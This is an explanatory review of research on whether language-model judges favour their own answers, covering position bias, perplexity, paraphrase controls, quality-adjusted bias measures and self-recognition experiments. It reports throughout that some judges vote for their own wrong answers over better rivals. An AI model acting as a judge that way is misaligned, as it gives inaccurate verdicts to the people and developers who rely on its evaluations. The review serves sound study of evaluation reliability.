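# Do language-model judges favour their own answers for style or for quality? The evidence from paraphrase controls

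## What self-preference is and what rewording an answer can test

A language-model judge is a language model used to score an answer or to choose the better of two. Self-preference is the tendency of such a judge to favour its own answers. Researchers first reported it in 2023 and still disagree about its cause.

One comparison shows why the cause of self-preference is hard to identify. A user of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply, asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, listed ten without preamble. GPT-4, its stronger successor, first explained that as a language model it could not see the objects around the user, then listed ten items and asked for more context. Five items appear in both lists. The user voted for GPT-3.5-Turbo's reply. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias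 in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave the same pair to GPT-4 as a judge, without telling it which model wrote which reply, and GPT-4 chose its own. GPT-3.5-Turbo also chose its own reply when it was the judge, but its choice agreed with the human vote.

There are four possible explanations for GPT-4's choice. Its reply may be better by some reasonable standard, since it states what the model cannot know and offers to narrow the list. GPT-4 may have detected signs that it wrote the reply. The opening formula about being a language model may be highly predictable to GPT-4, and perhaps GPT-4 favours predictable text whoever wrote it. Or it may judge both replies by the rule it followed when writing its own, which is to state its limits before answering. Wataoka and colleagues argue that predictable wording is the general cause, but they could not measure predictability for GPT-4. For cases like this one,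 they suggest that advanced models reward answers that follow the models' own policies.

Rewording an answer can help tell some of these reasons apart. In a paraphrase control, researchers reword an answer while keeping its meaning, then compare the judge's verdicts before and after. If GPT-4 stops preferring its own list after the rewording, the wording probably mattered. If it still prefers the list, the reason more likely lies in the content.

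### How a judge gives its verdict

Human raters are slow and expensive, and open-ended questions have no answer key for a program to check against. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined strong language models as a substitute for human raters and described the formats that most later work uses. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. Pairwise comparison is better at detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading scales better, but its results are likely to change more when the judge model changes.

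Many experiments measure the judge's confidence in each possible verdict, not just the verdict itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers can look up the probability it gave each of the two verdicts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) rescale these two probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, a judge that puts 0.6 on the first answer and 0.2 on the second has a confidence of 0.75 in the first. For single answers, they ask the judge for a rating from one to five and average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. With these scores, researchers can measure how a rewrite shifts the judge's confidence even when the verdict stays the same.

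Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. That figure overstates the judge's reliability, because two raters who guess will also agree fairly often. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues had built. After correcting for chance, they found a Cohen's kappa between 0.38 and 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement among humans explains some of the shortfall, but cues unrelated to quality could still influence many of the judges' verdicts.

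### Position bias and its remedy

The simplest of these cues is the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers, and showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. When the verdict changed with the order, the judge usually picked whichever answer came first.

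The remedy is to show the judge both orders, but studies differ in how they treat conflicting verdicts. Zheng and colleagues count a conflict as a tie. Panickssery and colleagues average the confidence scores over both orders, as do Wataoka and colleagues. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, discard the pair. Because of this choice, two studies can correctly report different figures for the same judge. Suppose position decides half of a judge's verdicts, and in the other half the judge picks its own answer 70% of the time. Averaging gives a self-preference of 60%, because the verdicts decided by position split evenly. Discarding the conflicting pairs gives 70%.

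Position bias is now small in many judges, but not all. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first differs from one half, and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Swapping the order of the answers changed 9% of the median judge's verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Running the same prompt several times does not reveal the bias, since Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time because it kept favouring the same position.

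Swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict much more often when they are close in quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models write summaries of the same length for 200 newspaper articles and forced the judges to pick a winner. Swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, and the judges mostly favoured the summary printed next to the article. Zarei and colleagues interpret this as judges falling back on position when little else separates the summaries. They found no overall self-preference in this setting, where only one model served as both writer and judge.

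A paraphrase control can create the same situation. If the judge chose an answer for its style and the rewrite removes that style, the judge may then choose by the order of the answers alone. Averaging the verdicts from both orders would then show self-preference falling towards 50%. Discarding conflicting verdicts would remove more pairs after the rewrite than before it, so the two figures would describe different sets of questions. Studies that use a paraphrase control therefore need to report the share of conflicting verdicts along with the preference.

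### Self-preference, quality and self-recognition

A judge that favours its own answers may be right to do so, because a strong model often writes the better answer. Panickssery and colleagues concede that self-preference can be justified on these grounds. Mahbub and Feng therefore distinguish harmful self-preference, where a judge chooses its own answer although the rival answer is objectively better, from legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is the better one.

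To sort verdicts in this way, a researcher needs a gold judgment, which is an outside standard of quality such as human labels, a program that checks the answer, or a panel of other models. For the blue items, the only gold judgment is one person's vote. GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with that vote and GPT-4 did not, but a single vote on a matter of taste is weak evidence of quality, and most of the stronger experiments use questions with a known right answer. The raw share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself is not enough to sort verdicts, because it does not show which answers were better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of models that grade medical answers, rejects the raw share as a sufficient measure for this reason, and compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank that outside judges give it.

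Self-recognition, which is distinct from self-preference, is a model's measured ability to tell its own text from other text when asked. The test uses the same texts as a quality comparison, but the model has to say which of two texts it wrote, or whether it wrote a single text. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in a purely empirical sense and do not claim that a model has any notion of itself. They also point out that a model could favour its own text without being able to identify it. A good recognition score does not show that a model uses this ability when grading, since judges in an ordinary comparison are asked about quality and not authorship.

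### The first reports

Zheng and colleagues gave an early account of self-preference, which they called self-enhancement bias. They compared six models' win rates under different language-model judges with their win rates under human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data, so they declined to say whether the bias existed. They wrote that a controlled study is difficult because one cannot easily rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

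*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) reported a clearer pattern in an older type of evaluator. Metrics such as BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore compute how probable a summary is under a model, given the source article or a human-written reference summary, and treat higher probability as higher quality. The paper tested 20 such evaluators, built from several model families, on summaries of 500 articles from each of two news collections. Evaluators tended to give inflated scores to summaries from their own underlying model, and the inflation was greatest when they had only the article and no reference.

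Model family did not explain all of these results. T5 evaluators trained on XSUM, a collection of very short news summaries, gave higher scores to summaries from BART models trained on XSUM than to summaries from T5 models without that training. Here a shared style mattered more than a shared origin, which suggests that familiarity and authorship are different things. These findings do not apply directly to modern judges. When the score is a probability, a model is almost guaranteed to score its own probable text highly. A chat model that reads two answers and names a winner is not asked to calculate probabilities, and whether they influence its verdict anyway has to be tested by experiment.

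### Perplexity

The usual measure of how familiar a text is to a model is perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, start from the basic operation: a language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store, so in practice one adds logarithms instead. Perplexity takes the average of those logarithms, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm. For a text of n tokens, in the form that Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives,

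perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p )

where p is the probability of each token given everything before it, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Lower perplexity means that the model found the text more expected. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens at every step.

Suppose a judge assigns the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a text. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. If a synonym with probability 0.05 replaces one of the tokens with probability 0.5, and the other probabilities stay the same, the average logarithm drops to about −1.62. The perplexity rises to about 5.0, although the meaning of the text is the same.

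The same substitution has less effect on the perplexity of a longer answer. In an answer of 100 tokens, it would raise perplexity by only about 2%, because it is averaged with 99 other tokens. The true figure varies, since a real synonym also changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. If swapping a word or two in a long answer changes a judge's verdicts a lot, average perplexity does not easily explain it.

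Perplexity matters to self-preference because a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives high probability, and most of those tokens remain likely when it reads the text later, even under a different prompt. Wataoka and colleagues confirmed this for every judge whose probabilities they could obtain: each judge's own answers had lower perplexity for it, on average, than other models' answers. Ordinary comparisons therefore confound authorship with low perplexity, and an experiment has to be designed to separate them.

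### Four explanations and their predictions

The readings of the blue-items case correspond to the explanations that researchers have put forward for self-preference in general.

The first is that the judge's own answer is better in quality, so a competent outsider would pick it too.

The second explanation, recognised authorship, is that the judge responds to signs that it wrote the text. Panickssery and colleagues proposed this as a cause of self-preference. They suggested paraphrasing as a future test, since self-preference should weaken if the judge can no longer tell that it wrote the reworded text.

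According to the familiarity account, judges favour text they find predictable (low in perplexity), whoever wrote it, and they favour their own answers because those tend to be low in perplexity. If so, a judge should favour another author's answer just as strongly when it is equally predictable.

Finally, shared belief concerns what an answer claims. A model that misreads a story will choose the wrong option when it answers a question about the story. When it judges, it will misread the story again and favour the wrong answer because it agrees with that answer. Mahbub and Feng use the term for the agreement that remains after stylistic differences are removed.

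Researchers have tried three main kinds of rewording. In the first, they change a few words of the judge's own answer. In the second, called judge paraphrasing, the judge rewords the rival answer. In the third, called third-party rewriting, a model that is neither the judge nor the rival rewrites both answers. The table shows the change in self-preference that each explanation predicts, assuming the rewrite preserves meaning and quality.

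| Explanation | (a) A few words of the judge's own answer change | (b) The judge rewords the rival answer | (c) A third party rewrites both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better quality | No change: the merits are the same | No change | No change |
| Recognised authorship, from wording | Falls: the answer shows fewer signs of its author | Falls: both answers carry the judge's style | Falls: neither answer carries the judge's style |
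| Familiar wording | Falls: the answer becomes less predictable | Falls: the rival answer becomes more predictable | Falls: the gap in predictability narrows |
| Shared belief | No change: the claims are the same | No change | No change |

The rows for recognised authorship and familiar wording are the same in every column. Changes that make a text less recognisable by its wording also tend to make it less predictable to its author, so a fall in self-preference supports both explanations equally. The size of the fall might in principle distinguish them, but neither explanation includes an estimate of how steeply a judge's verdict should respond. The rows for quality and shared belief also match. Rewording alone can therefore show whether wording matters, but not why it matters or what causes self-preference if it doesn't.

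Separating the remaining explanations takes other measurements. Researchers can separate recognition from familiarity by comparing answers at equal perplexity, or by checking whether self-preference is stronger on texts that the judge identifies as its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses both methods and finds some self-preference left among the most predictable texts, so the familiarity account remains in dispute. A gold judgment separates quality from shared belief. When the rival answer is objectively better, a judge that tracks quality should choose it, while a judge that follows its own belief should repeat its mistake. Even that mistake may have little to do with whose answer it is, because a judge that cannot solve a question may prefer a wrong answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov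 and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's answers.

A judge could also recognise an answer as its own by the conclusion it reaches. Recognition would then survive a perfect paraphrase and give the same result as shared belief in the table. The explanations can also act together. Mahbub and Feng report that self-preference fell when they changed two words of the judge's answer and rose when the judge reworded the rival's, a combination that no single row predicts.

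### Two threats to the test

The predictions in the table hold only if the rewrite doesn't change the answer's quality, an objection Zheng and colleagues raised at the start. The effect of a change in quality depends on which answer is reworded. A clumsy synonym in the judge's own answer makes it slightly worse, so the judge may fairly reject it, which looks like weaker self-preference. If the judge rewords the rival answer, self-preference appears to grow when the rewrite drops a supporting detail and to shrink when it polishes the prose. A third-party rewrite of both answers can reduce a real difference in quality between them, so that even legitimate self-preference declines.

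One useful check is to show the same original and reworded answers to judges that wrote neither. If these judges change their verdicts as much as the judge that wrote the answer, the rewrite has probably altered the quality. If the writer's verdicts change much more, the change depends on who wrote the text. Mahbub and Feng use this check, and they also ask human raters to compare the original and reworded versions directly. However, human raters can report only differences they notice, and a language model may react to smaller ones.

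The rewrite may also leave traces of the author. A paraphrase keeps the order of the points, the level of detail, the conclusion (by design) and often the length, any of which might identify the writer. If self-preference survives a rewrite, recognition may never have mattered, or the judge may still have recognised its own text. Repeating the self-recognition test on the reworded pair helps to decide between these explanations. If the judge still picks out its own answer more often than chance, the rewrite has left identifying traces. The rewriter also adds its own style, and if it resembles the judge, the new wording may be more familiar to the judge than the old.

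GPT-4's list of blue items shows how reducing one of the two threats can increase the other. Replacing "coffee mug" with "cup" would hardly change the quality, but the opening remark about being a language model would still reveal the author. Deleting that remark would hide the author better, but it would also remove something a reader might have liked or disliked.

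## How much self-preference remains once quality is accounted for

Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B compared its own solutions to 500 competition mathematics problems with those of other models. It chose its own 86% of the time against the much smaller Mistral-7B, but 16% of the time against GPT-4o. Only the strength of the rival differed, so neither win rate is evidence for or against bias.

### Questions with checkable answers

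These two figures come from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which used questions whose answers a program can check. Besides the mathematics problems (MATH500), it used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU and a set of short Python tasks, MBPP+. Eleven judges from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals, and could pick a winner or declare a tie.

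Chen, Wei and colleagues report two main figures for each judge. The legitimate share is the percentage of the judge's votes for its own answer in which that answer was right, counting only questions where one answer was right and the other wrong. The harmful rate is the percentage of questions on which the judge chose its own answer, counting only those that it got wrong and the rival got right. The table gives both figures for five of the judges, averaged over the seven rivals.

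| Judge | MATH500: legitimate share / harmful rate | MMLU: legitimate share / harmful rate | MBPP+: legitimate share / harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% / 33% | 33% / 30% | 53% / 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% / 34% | 89% / 73% | 81% / 44% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81% / 64% | 69% / 47% | 87% / 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% / 58% | 41% / 54% | 49% / 47% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% / 86% | 84% / 74% | 85% / 63% |

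So most of the self-preference of the strongest judges was legitimate. But when a strong judge's own answer was wrong, the judge often still preferred it, and Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that stronger models are worse at recognising their own mistakes. The trend has exceptions. On the Python tasks, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful rate of 65%, compared with 44% for Llama-3.3-70B, and in the Gemma family the larger model did slightly better on both MMLU and MBPP+.

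A high legitimate share does not by itself show that a judge recognises quality. Suppose a model and its rival answer 100 questions that only one of them gets right, and the model is right on 90. If it always votes for itself without reading either answer, its legitimate share is 90%. The figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of rival. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, it falls from an average of 84% to 45% when the rival is GPT-4o.

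The harmful rate does not have this flaw, but for strong judges it is calculated from few cases. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a harmful rate of 100% against five rivals, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The 86% average weights all seven rivals equally, although a weak model seldom solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B fails. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they listed only 20 such cases for this judge.

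The harmful rate fell when the judge reasoned in writing before its verdict, from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 and from 48% to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. The drop in mathematics suggests that the judge cast some harmful votes only because it had not worked the problem out.

### Subtracting a gold judgment

For open-ended requests, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, take their gold judgment from a panel of three models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the panel gives the same answers. (The letters stand for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge.)

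The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn a difference between two scores into a probability of preferring one. It uses the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as the first pulls ahead. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that a judge scores an answer by its true quality plus a bias, and that the bias is zero for other models' answers. Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the rival's, and let b be the bias. The judge then prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), while an unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ). Averaging the difference over all questions gives

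DBG = E[ σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) ]

If the judge's answer is slightly better (δ = 0.4) and the bias is b = 0.5, an unbiased judge would choose that answer with probability σ(0.4) = 0.60 and the biased judge with probability σ(0.9) = 0.71, so the DBG score is 11 percentage points. If the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3) and the bias is the same, the probabilities are 0.953 and 0.971, and the score is less than 2 points.

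The same bias produces a sixth of the score because the difference in quality already largely determines which answer the judge prefers. For a small bias, the score is roughly b × σ(δ)(1 − σ(δ)), where σ(δ)(1 − σ(δ)) is largest when the answers are equally good. DBG scores from evenly matched models are therefore not directly comparable with scores from a lopsided pair.

On 500 open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval collection, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while the panel gave it 54.5%. Its DBG score, the first figure minus the second, is therefore −2.2 points, although the 52.3% alone would suggest a mild preference for itself. Llama-3.1-70B split the same pairs evenly, giving its own answers a win rate 4.5 points higher than the panel did. With 500 questions, sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 2 points, so the result for Qwen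 is best read as no detectable net bias.

Small models had far higher DBG scores than large ones. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. When the versions of Llama-3.1 without instruction training judged each other's answers, the 8B model scored 21.6 points and the 70B model 0.4. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference and recommend them as judges.

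Much of this difference may come from guessing. A judge that picks at random gives itself a 50% win rate however good its answers are. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points even though it has no preference for itself. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the released data and found this pattern for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which gave its own losing answers an average probability of 49.8% and losing answers from other models 50.0%.

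### Why the two studies disagree about size

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference tends to grow with a model's strength, and Chen, Wang and colleagues found that bias shrinks with size. Both can be true of the same models. Roytburg and colleagues split the gap between a judge's verdicts and the gold judgment into two parts:

bias = (share of questions lost × rate of voting for itself on those) − (share won × rate of not voting for itself on those)

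A strong judge might give the better answer on 90 questions out of 100. If it votes for itself on 8 of the 10 questions where its answer is worse, and against itself on 8 of the 90 where its answer is better, its harmful rate is 80% but its net bias (undeserved votes minus missed ones) is zero. A weak judge that gives the better answer on only 10 questions and votes at random would have a harmful rate of 50% and a net bias of 40 points (45 undeserved votes minus 5 missed ones). The strong judge is more likely to vote for its own answer when that answer is worse, but its answer is worse on far fewer questions.

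A judge with a DBG score near zero may therefore still show harmful self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B scored −2.2 points, but it could have cast a fair number of undeserved votes for itself, offset by cases in which it did not pick its own answer when that answer was better.

### Can a panel of models serve as the standard?

Chen, Wang and colleagues checked their panel against human annotators on 100 requests answered by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, and the humans gave it 63%. The panel and the humans agreed on 74% of individual requests, a kappa of about 0.43 after correcting for chance, which is within the range that Norman and colleagues found for single judges. The win rates match better than the individual verdicts because errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the win rates matter most for measuring an average bias.

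The check used two models from one family, however, so it could not show whether the panel favours the style of Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Averaging three models removes their individual biases only if those biases differ. If all three favour long, heavily formatted answers, the gold judgment will too. Roytburg and colleagues found kappas of 0.60 to 0.68 between panel members, but shared preferences could produce that agreement as easily as accuracy could.

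The scores also depend on which models are on the panel. Chen, Wang and colleagues dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the panel before an experiment in which it rewrote both answers, then scored the original answers again. For the pair of Llama-3.1 models without instruction training, the 70B model's score rose from 0.4 to 3.3 points and the 8B model's fell from 21.6 to 18.7. Both changed by 2.9 points in opposite directions, as they would if the gold win rate had shifted by that amount. Many of the larger judges score within two or three points of zero, a gap too small for a panel like this to settle, though it can detect a gap of 20 points.

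### Comparing one wrong answer with another

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer might have voted for another model's wrong answer too, and even a perfect gold judgment can't rule this out. Roytburg and colleagues designed the Evaluator Quality Baseline to test for it. They take questions on which the judge's answer loses to a rival's according to the gold judgment, and record the probability the judge assigns to its own answer. Then they replace that answer with one from another model that also loses to the same rival, and record the probability the judge assigns to the replacement, averaging over several such models if available. The difference between the two probabilities is the extra probability the judge assigns to an answer because it is its own.

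They applied this test to four earlier experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues; Chen, Wang and colleagues; Panickssery and colleagues; and Mahbub and Feng. The test covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 queries in total. The table shows some of the results. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test, and CNN/DailyMail is a collection of news articles that models summarised.

| Judge and dataset | Vote for its own losing answer | Vote for another model's losing answer | Surplus (points) |
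|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The surplus was zero or negative for seven of eleven judges on MATH500, but statistically significant for seven of eleven on MMLU, including every Qwen model. Harmful self-preference in the strict sense therefore exists, but it is smaller than it appeared from the earlier figures and occurs only in some judges on some tasks.

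In the latest version of their paper, Roytburg and colleagues write that 51% of initial findings stay statistically significant. Each finding is for a combination of one judge and one dataset, and 28 of the 54 combinations in their results pass the test. The figure does not mean that half of all individual votes were biased, although their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning could suggest this because it uses the word "examples".

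The other figure is 89.6%, which they describe as the possible reduction in measurement error. For each combination, they subtract the baseline from the vote for the judge's own losing answer and express the fall as a percentage of the original value. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, the fall from 62.0 to 19.3 is 69%. The 89.6% is the simple average of these falls over all the datasets except the news summaries. The fall exceeds 100% when the surplus is negative, and for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU it is 167%, so judges that vote against themselves raise the average and hide those with a large surplus. The average therefore doesn't show how many of a particular judge's harmful votes reflect self-preference. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, the share is nearer a third than a tenth.

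The baseline also gives reason to doubt that written reasoning reliably reduces self-preference. On MATH500, the surplus was larger when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, rising from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. On MMLU, however, the surplus for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 23.3 to 9.7. Reasoning may help judges make fewer mistakes in general without reliably making them fairer to other models' answers.

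The design assumes that the two losing answers are equally bad, but they may lose to the same rival by different margins. This could explain the negative values for news summaries, where the substitutes for GPT-4 included DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, which are later and very capable models. If their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, GPT-4 was right to give them more votes. Roytburg and colleagues answer that the overall win rates of judges and their substitutes correlate at 0.85, and that the results hardly change without substitutes from the judge's own provider. These findings make a large mismatch unlikely on average, but don't rule one out in a particular dataset.

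They also found that judges are about as uncertain when voting on their own losing answers as on other models' losing answers, and take this as a sign that difficulty drives the votes. This evidence is weaker than it seems because their measure of uncertainty, Shannon entropy, is the same whether a judge gives an answer a probability of 30% or 70%, so it cannot show which answer the judge favours.

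The baseline correction may also understate how much style affects verdicts. If a judge favours a familiar way of writing and other models write in much the same way, their wrong answers benefit too. Subtracting the baseline then removes part of the preference that the familiarity account predicts, and leaves the judge's preference for its own answers over those of other models.

### Pairs of equal quality

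*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses only pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, with each pair shown in both orders.

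The measure of self-preference is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both presentation orders, minus a baseline. For the baseline, the judge compares pairs of answers written by two other models. One answer in each pair is arbitrarily labelled the target, and the baseline is the share of these pairs in which the judge picks the target in both orders.

Eight judges significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. An average over all judges would have hidden most of these differences.

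The baseline corrects only for position bias. Yang and colleagues argue that it removes general tastes, such as a liking for a certain style or length, but the target is arbitrary, so a judge that consistently prefers one of the two answers will pick the target about half the time, whatever its taste. The baseline therefore equals about half the share of verdicts that stay the same when the answers' order changes. A judge that writes numbered lists and likes them from anyone would still show a large positive bias. If it preferred a style other than its own, the bias would be negative, which may be what happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

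The baseline also identifies judges whose verdicts mean little. For Llama-3.2-3B it is 0.7%, so only about 1.4% of verdicts stayed the same when the answers switched order. Its almost zero bias reflects a near-total dependence on position rather than fairness.

Equal quality is also hard to establish. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin that defines an equal pair. Three human experts sorted 1,000 deliberately difficult answers into groups they judged equally good, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. Widening or narrowing the margin did not change the main conclusions. But if both scoring models overrate one system's answers, that system will appear biased against itself whenever it judges them correctly.

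### What could explain the remainder

Controlling for quality with gold judgments or matched pairs does not explain why a judge favours its own answers. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gives its own losing answers 19 points more than it gives other models' losing answers. This might be because it identifies the answers as its own, assigns their wording a high probability, or judges their claims to be correct. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, may make models favour certain ways of persuading, but they did not test this.

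One of their additional checks comes close to isolating shared belief. It repeated the comparison using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so the judge's opinion of the conclusion should help both answers equally. Averaged over the three datasets with checkable answers, the surplus stayed positive for three of the eleven judges: 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, each with a standard error of about 2.4. Agreement with the conclusion therefore cannot fully explain the surplus for these three judges.

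The answers still differed in reasoning as well as wording, and a judge that repeats its own faulty steps may find them convincing in any style. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that two versions of Llama-3.1-8B each gave their own answers more attention (the weight a model puts on each token as it reads) than the other version gave them. A model could do that because it recognises the text as its own or because the text resembles what it would have written.

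## Evidence that judges recognise their own text and favour it for that reason

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They tested this in 2024 on short news summaries, with three models that are long out of date. Later studies differ on whether models can recognise their own text at all, and much of the difference comes from how researchers put the question to the models.

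### The news summary experiment

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each summarised every article, writing a single sentence of at most 30 words for XSUM and three or four lines of highlights for CNN/DailyMail. Both collections also supply a human-written summary of every article. The researchers removed introductory phrases and bullet points and made the punctuation uniform, so that formatting would not reveal the source of a summary.

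The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to another author's and asked separately which one it preferred and which one it had written. They also showed it single summaries and asked whether it had written each one.

GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of the two other models and the human writers with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 performed close to chance, with average recognition scores between 0.48 and 0.54. GPT-4 also showed the strongest self-preference, scoring 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, where 0.5 means no preference.

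Human raters saw smaller differences in quality than GPT-4 did. They chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, and the researchers conclude that GPT-4's self-preference was out of proportion to the difference in quality. However, the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, because GPT-4's scores include comparisons with human-written summaries, which the raters did not compare with the models' summaries. All three models showed their greatest self-preference against the human-written summaries, which they also distinguished most easily from their own.

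### Training models to recognise their own summaries

Three models are too few to establish a relation between recognition and preference, so Panickssery and colleagues made more by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means training them further on examples of a task. The examples were pairs of summaries from 500 articles, labelled to show which summary the model had written. The other 500 articles were kept for testing. Panickssery and colleagues report that both models then recognised their own summaries with more than 90% accuracy. The detailed scores support this for GPT-3.5, at 0.90 on XSUM and 0.96 on CNN/DailyMail, but Llama 2's highest score after the same training was 0.79.

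Across all these models, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was close to linear. Training a model on one collection also raised its recognition and preference scores on the other.

Fine-tuning on any task might raise self-preference, so the researchers also trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They trained two more models, one to always answer "1" and one to answer at random. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5.

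| Training given to GPT-3.5 | XSUM: recognition / preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition / preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary (XSUM) | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
| Pick its own summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Pick the longer summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Pick the one with more vowels (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
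| Pick the more readable summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.62 / 0.63 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

In these controls, training on length sharply lowered self-preference on CNN/DailyMail, so fine-tuning does not always make a model favour itself. The control models also fit the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the other models, which Panickssery and colleagues count as evidence for their hypothesis.

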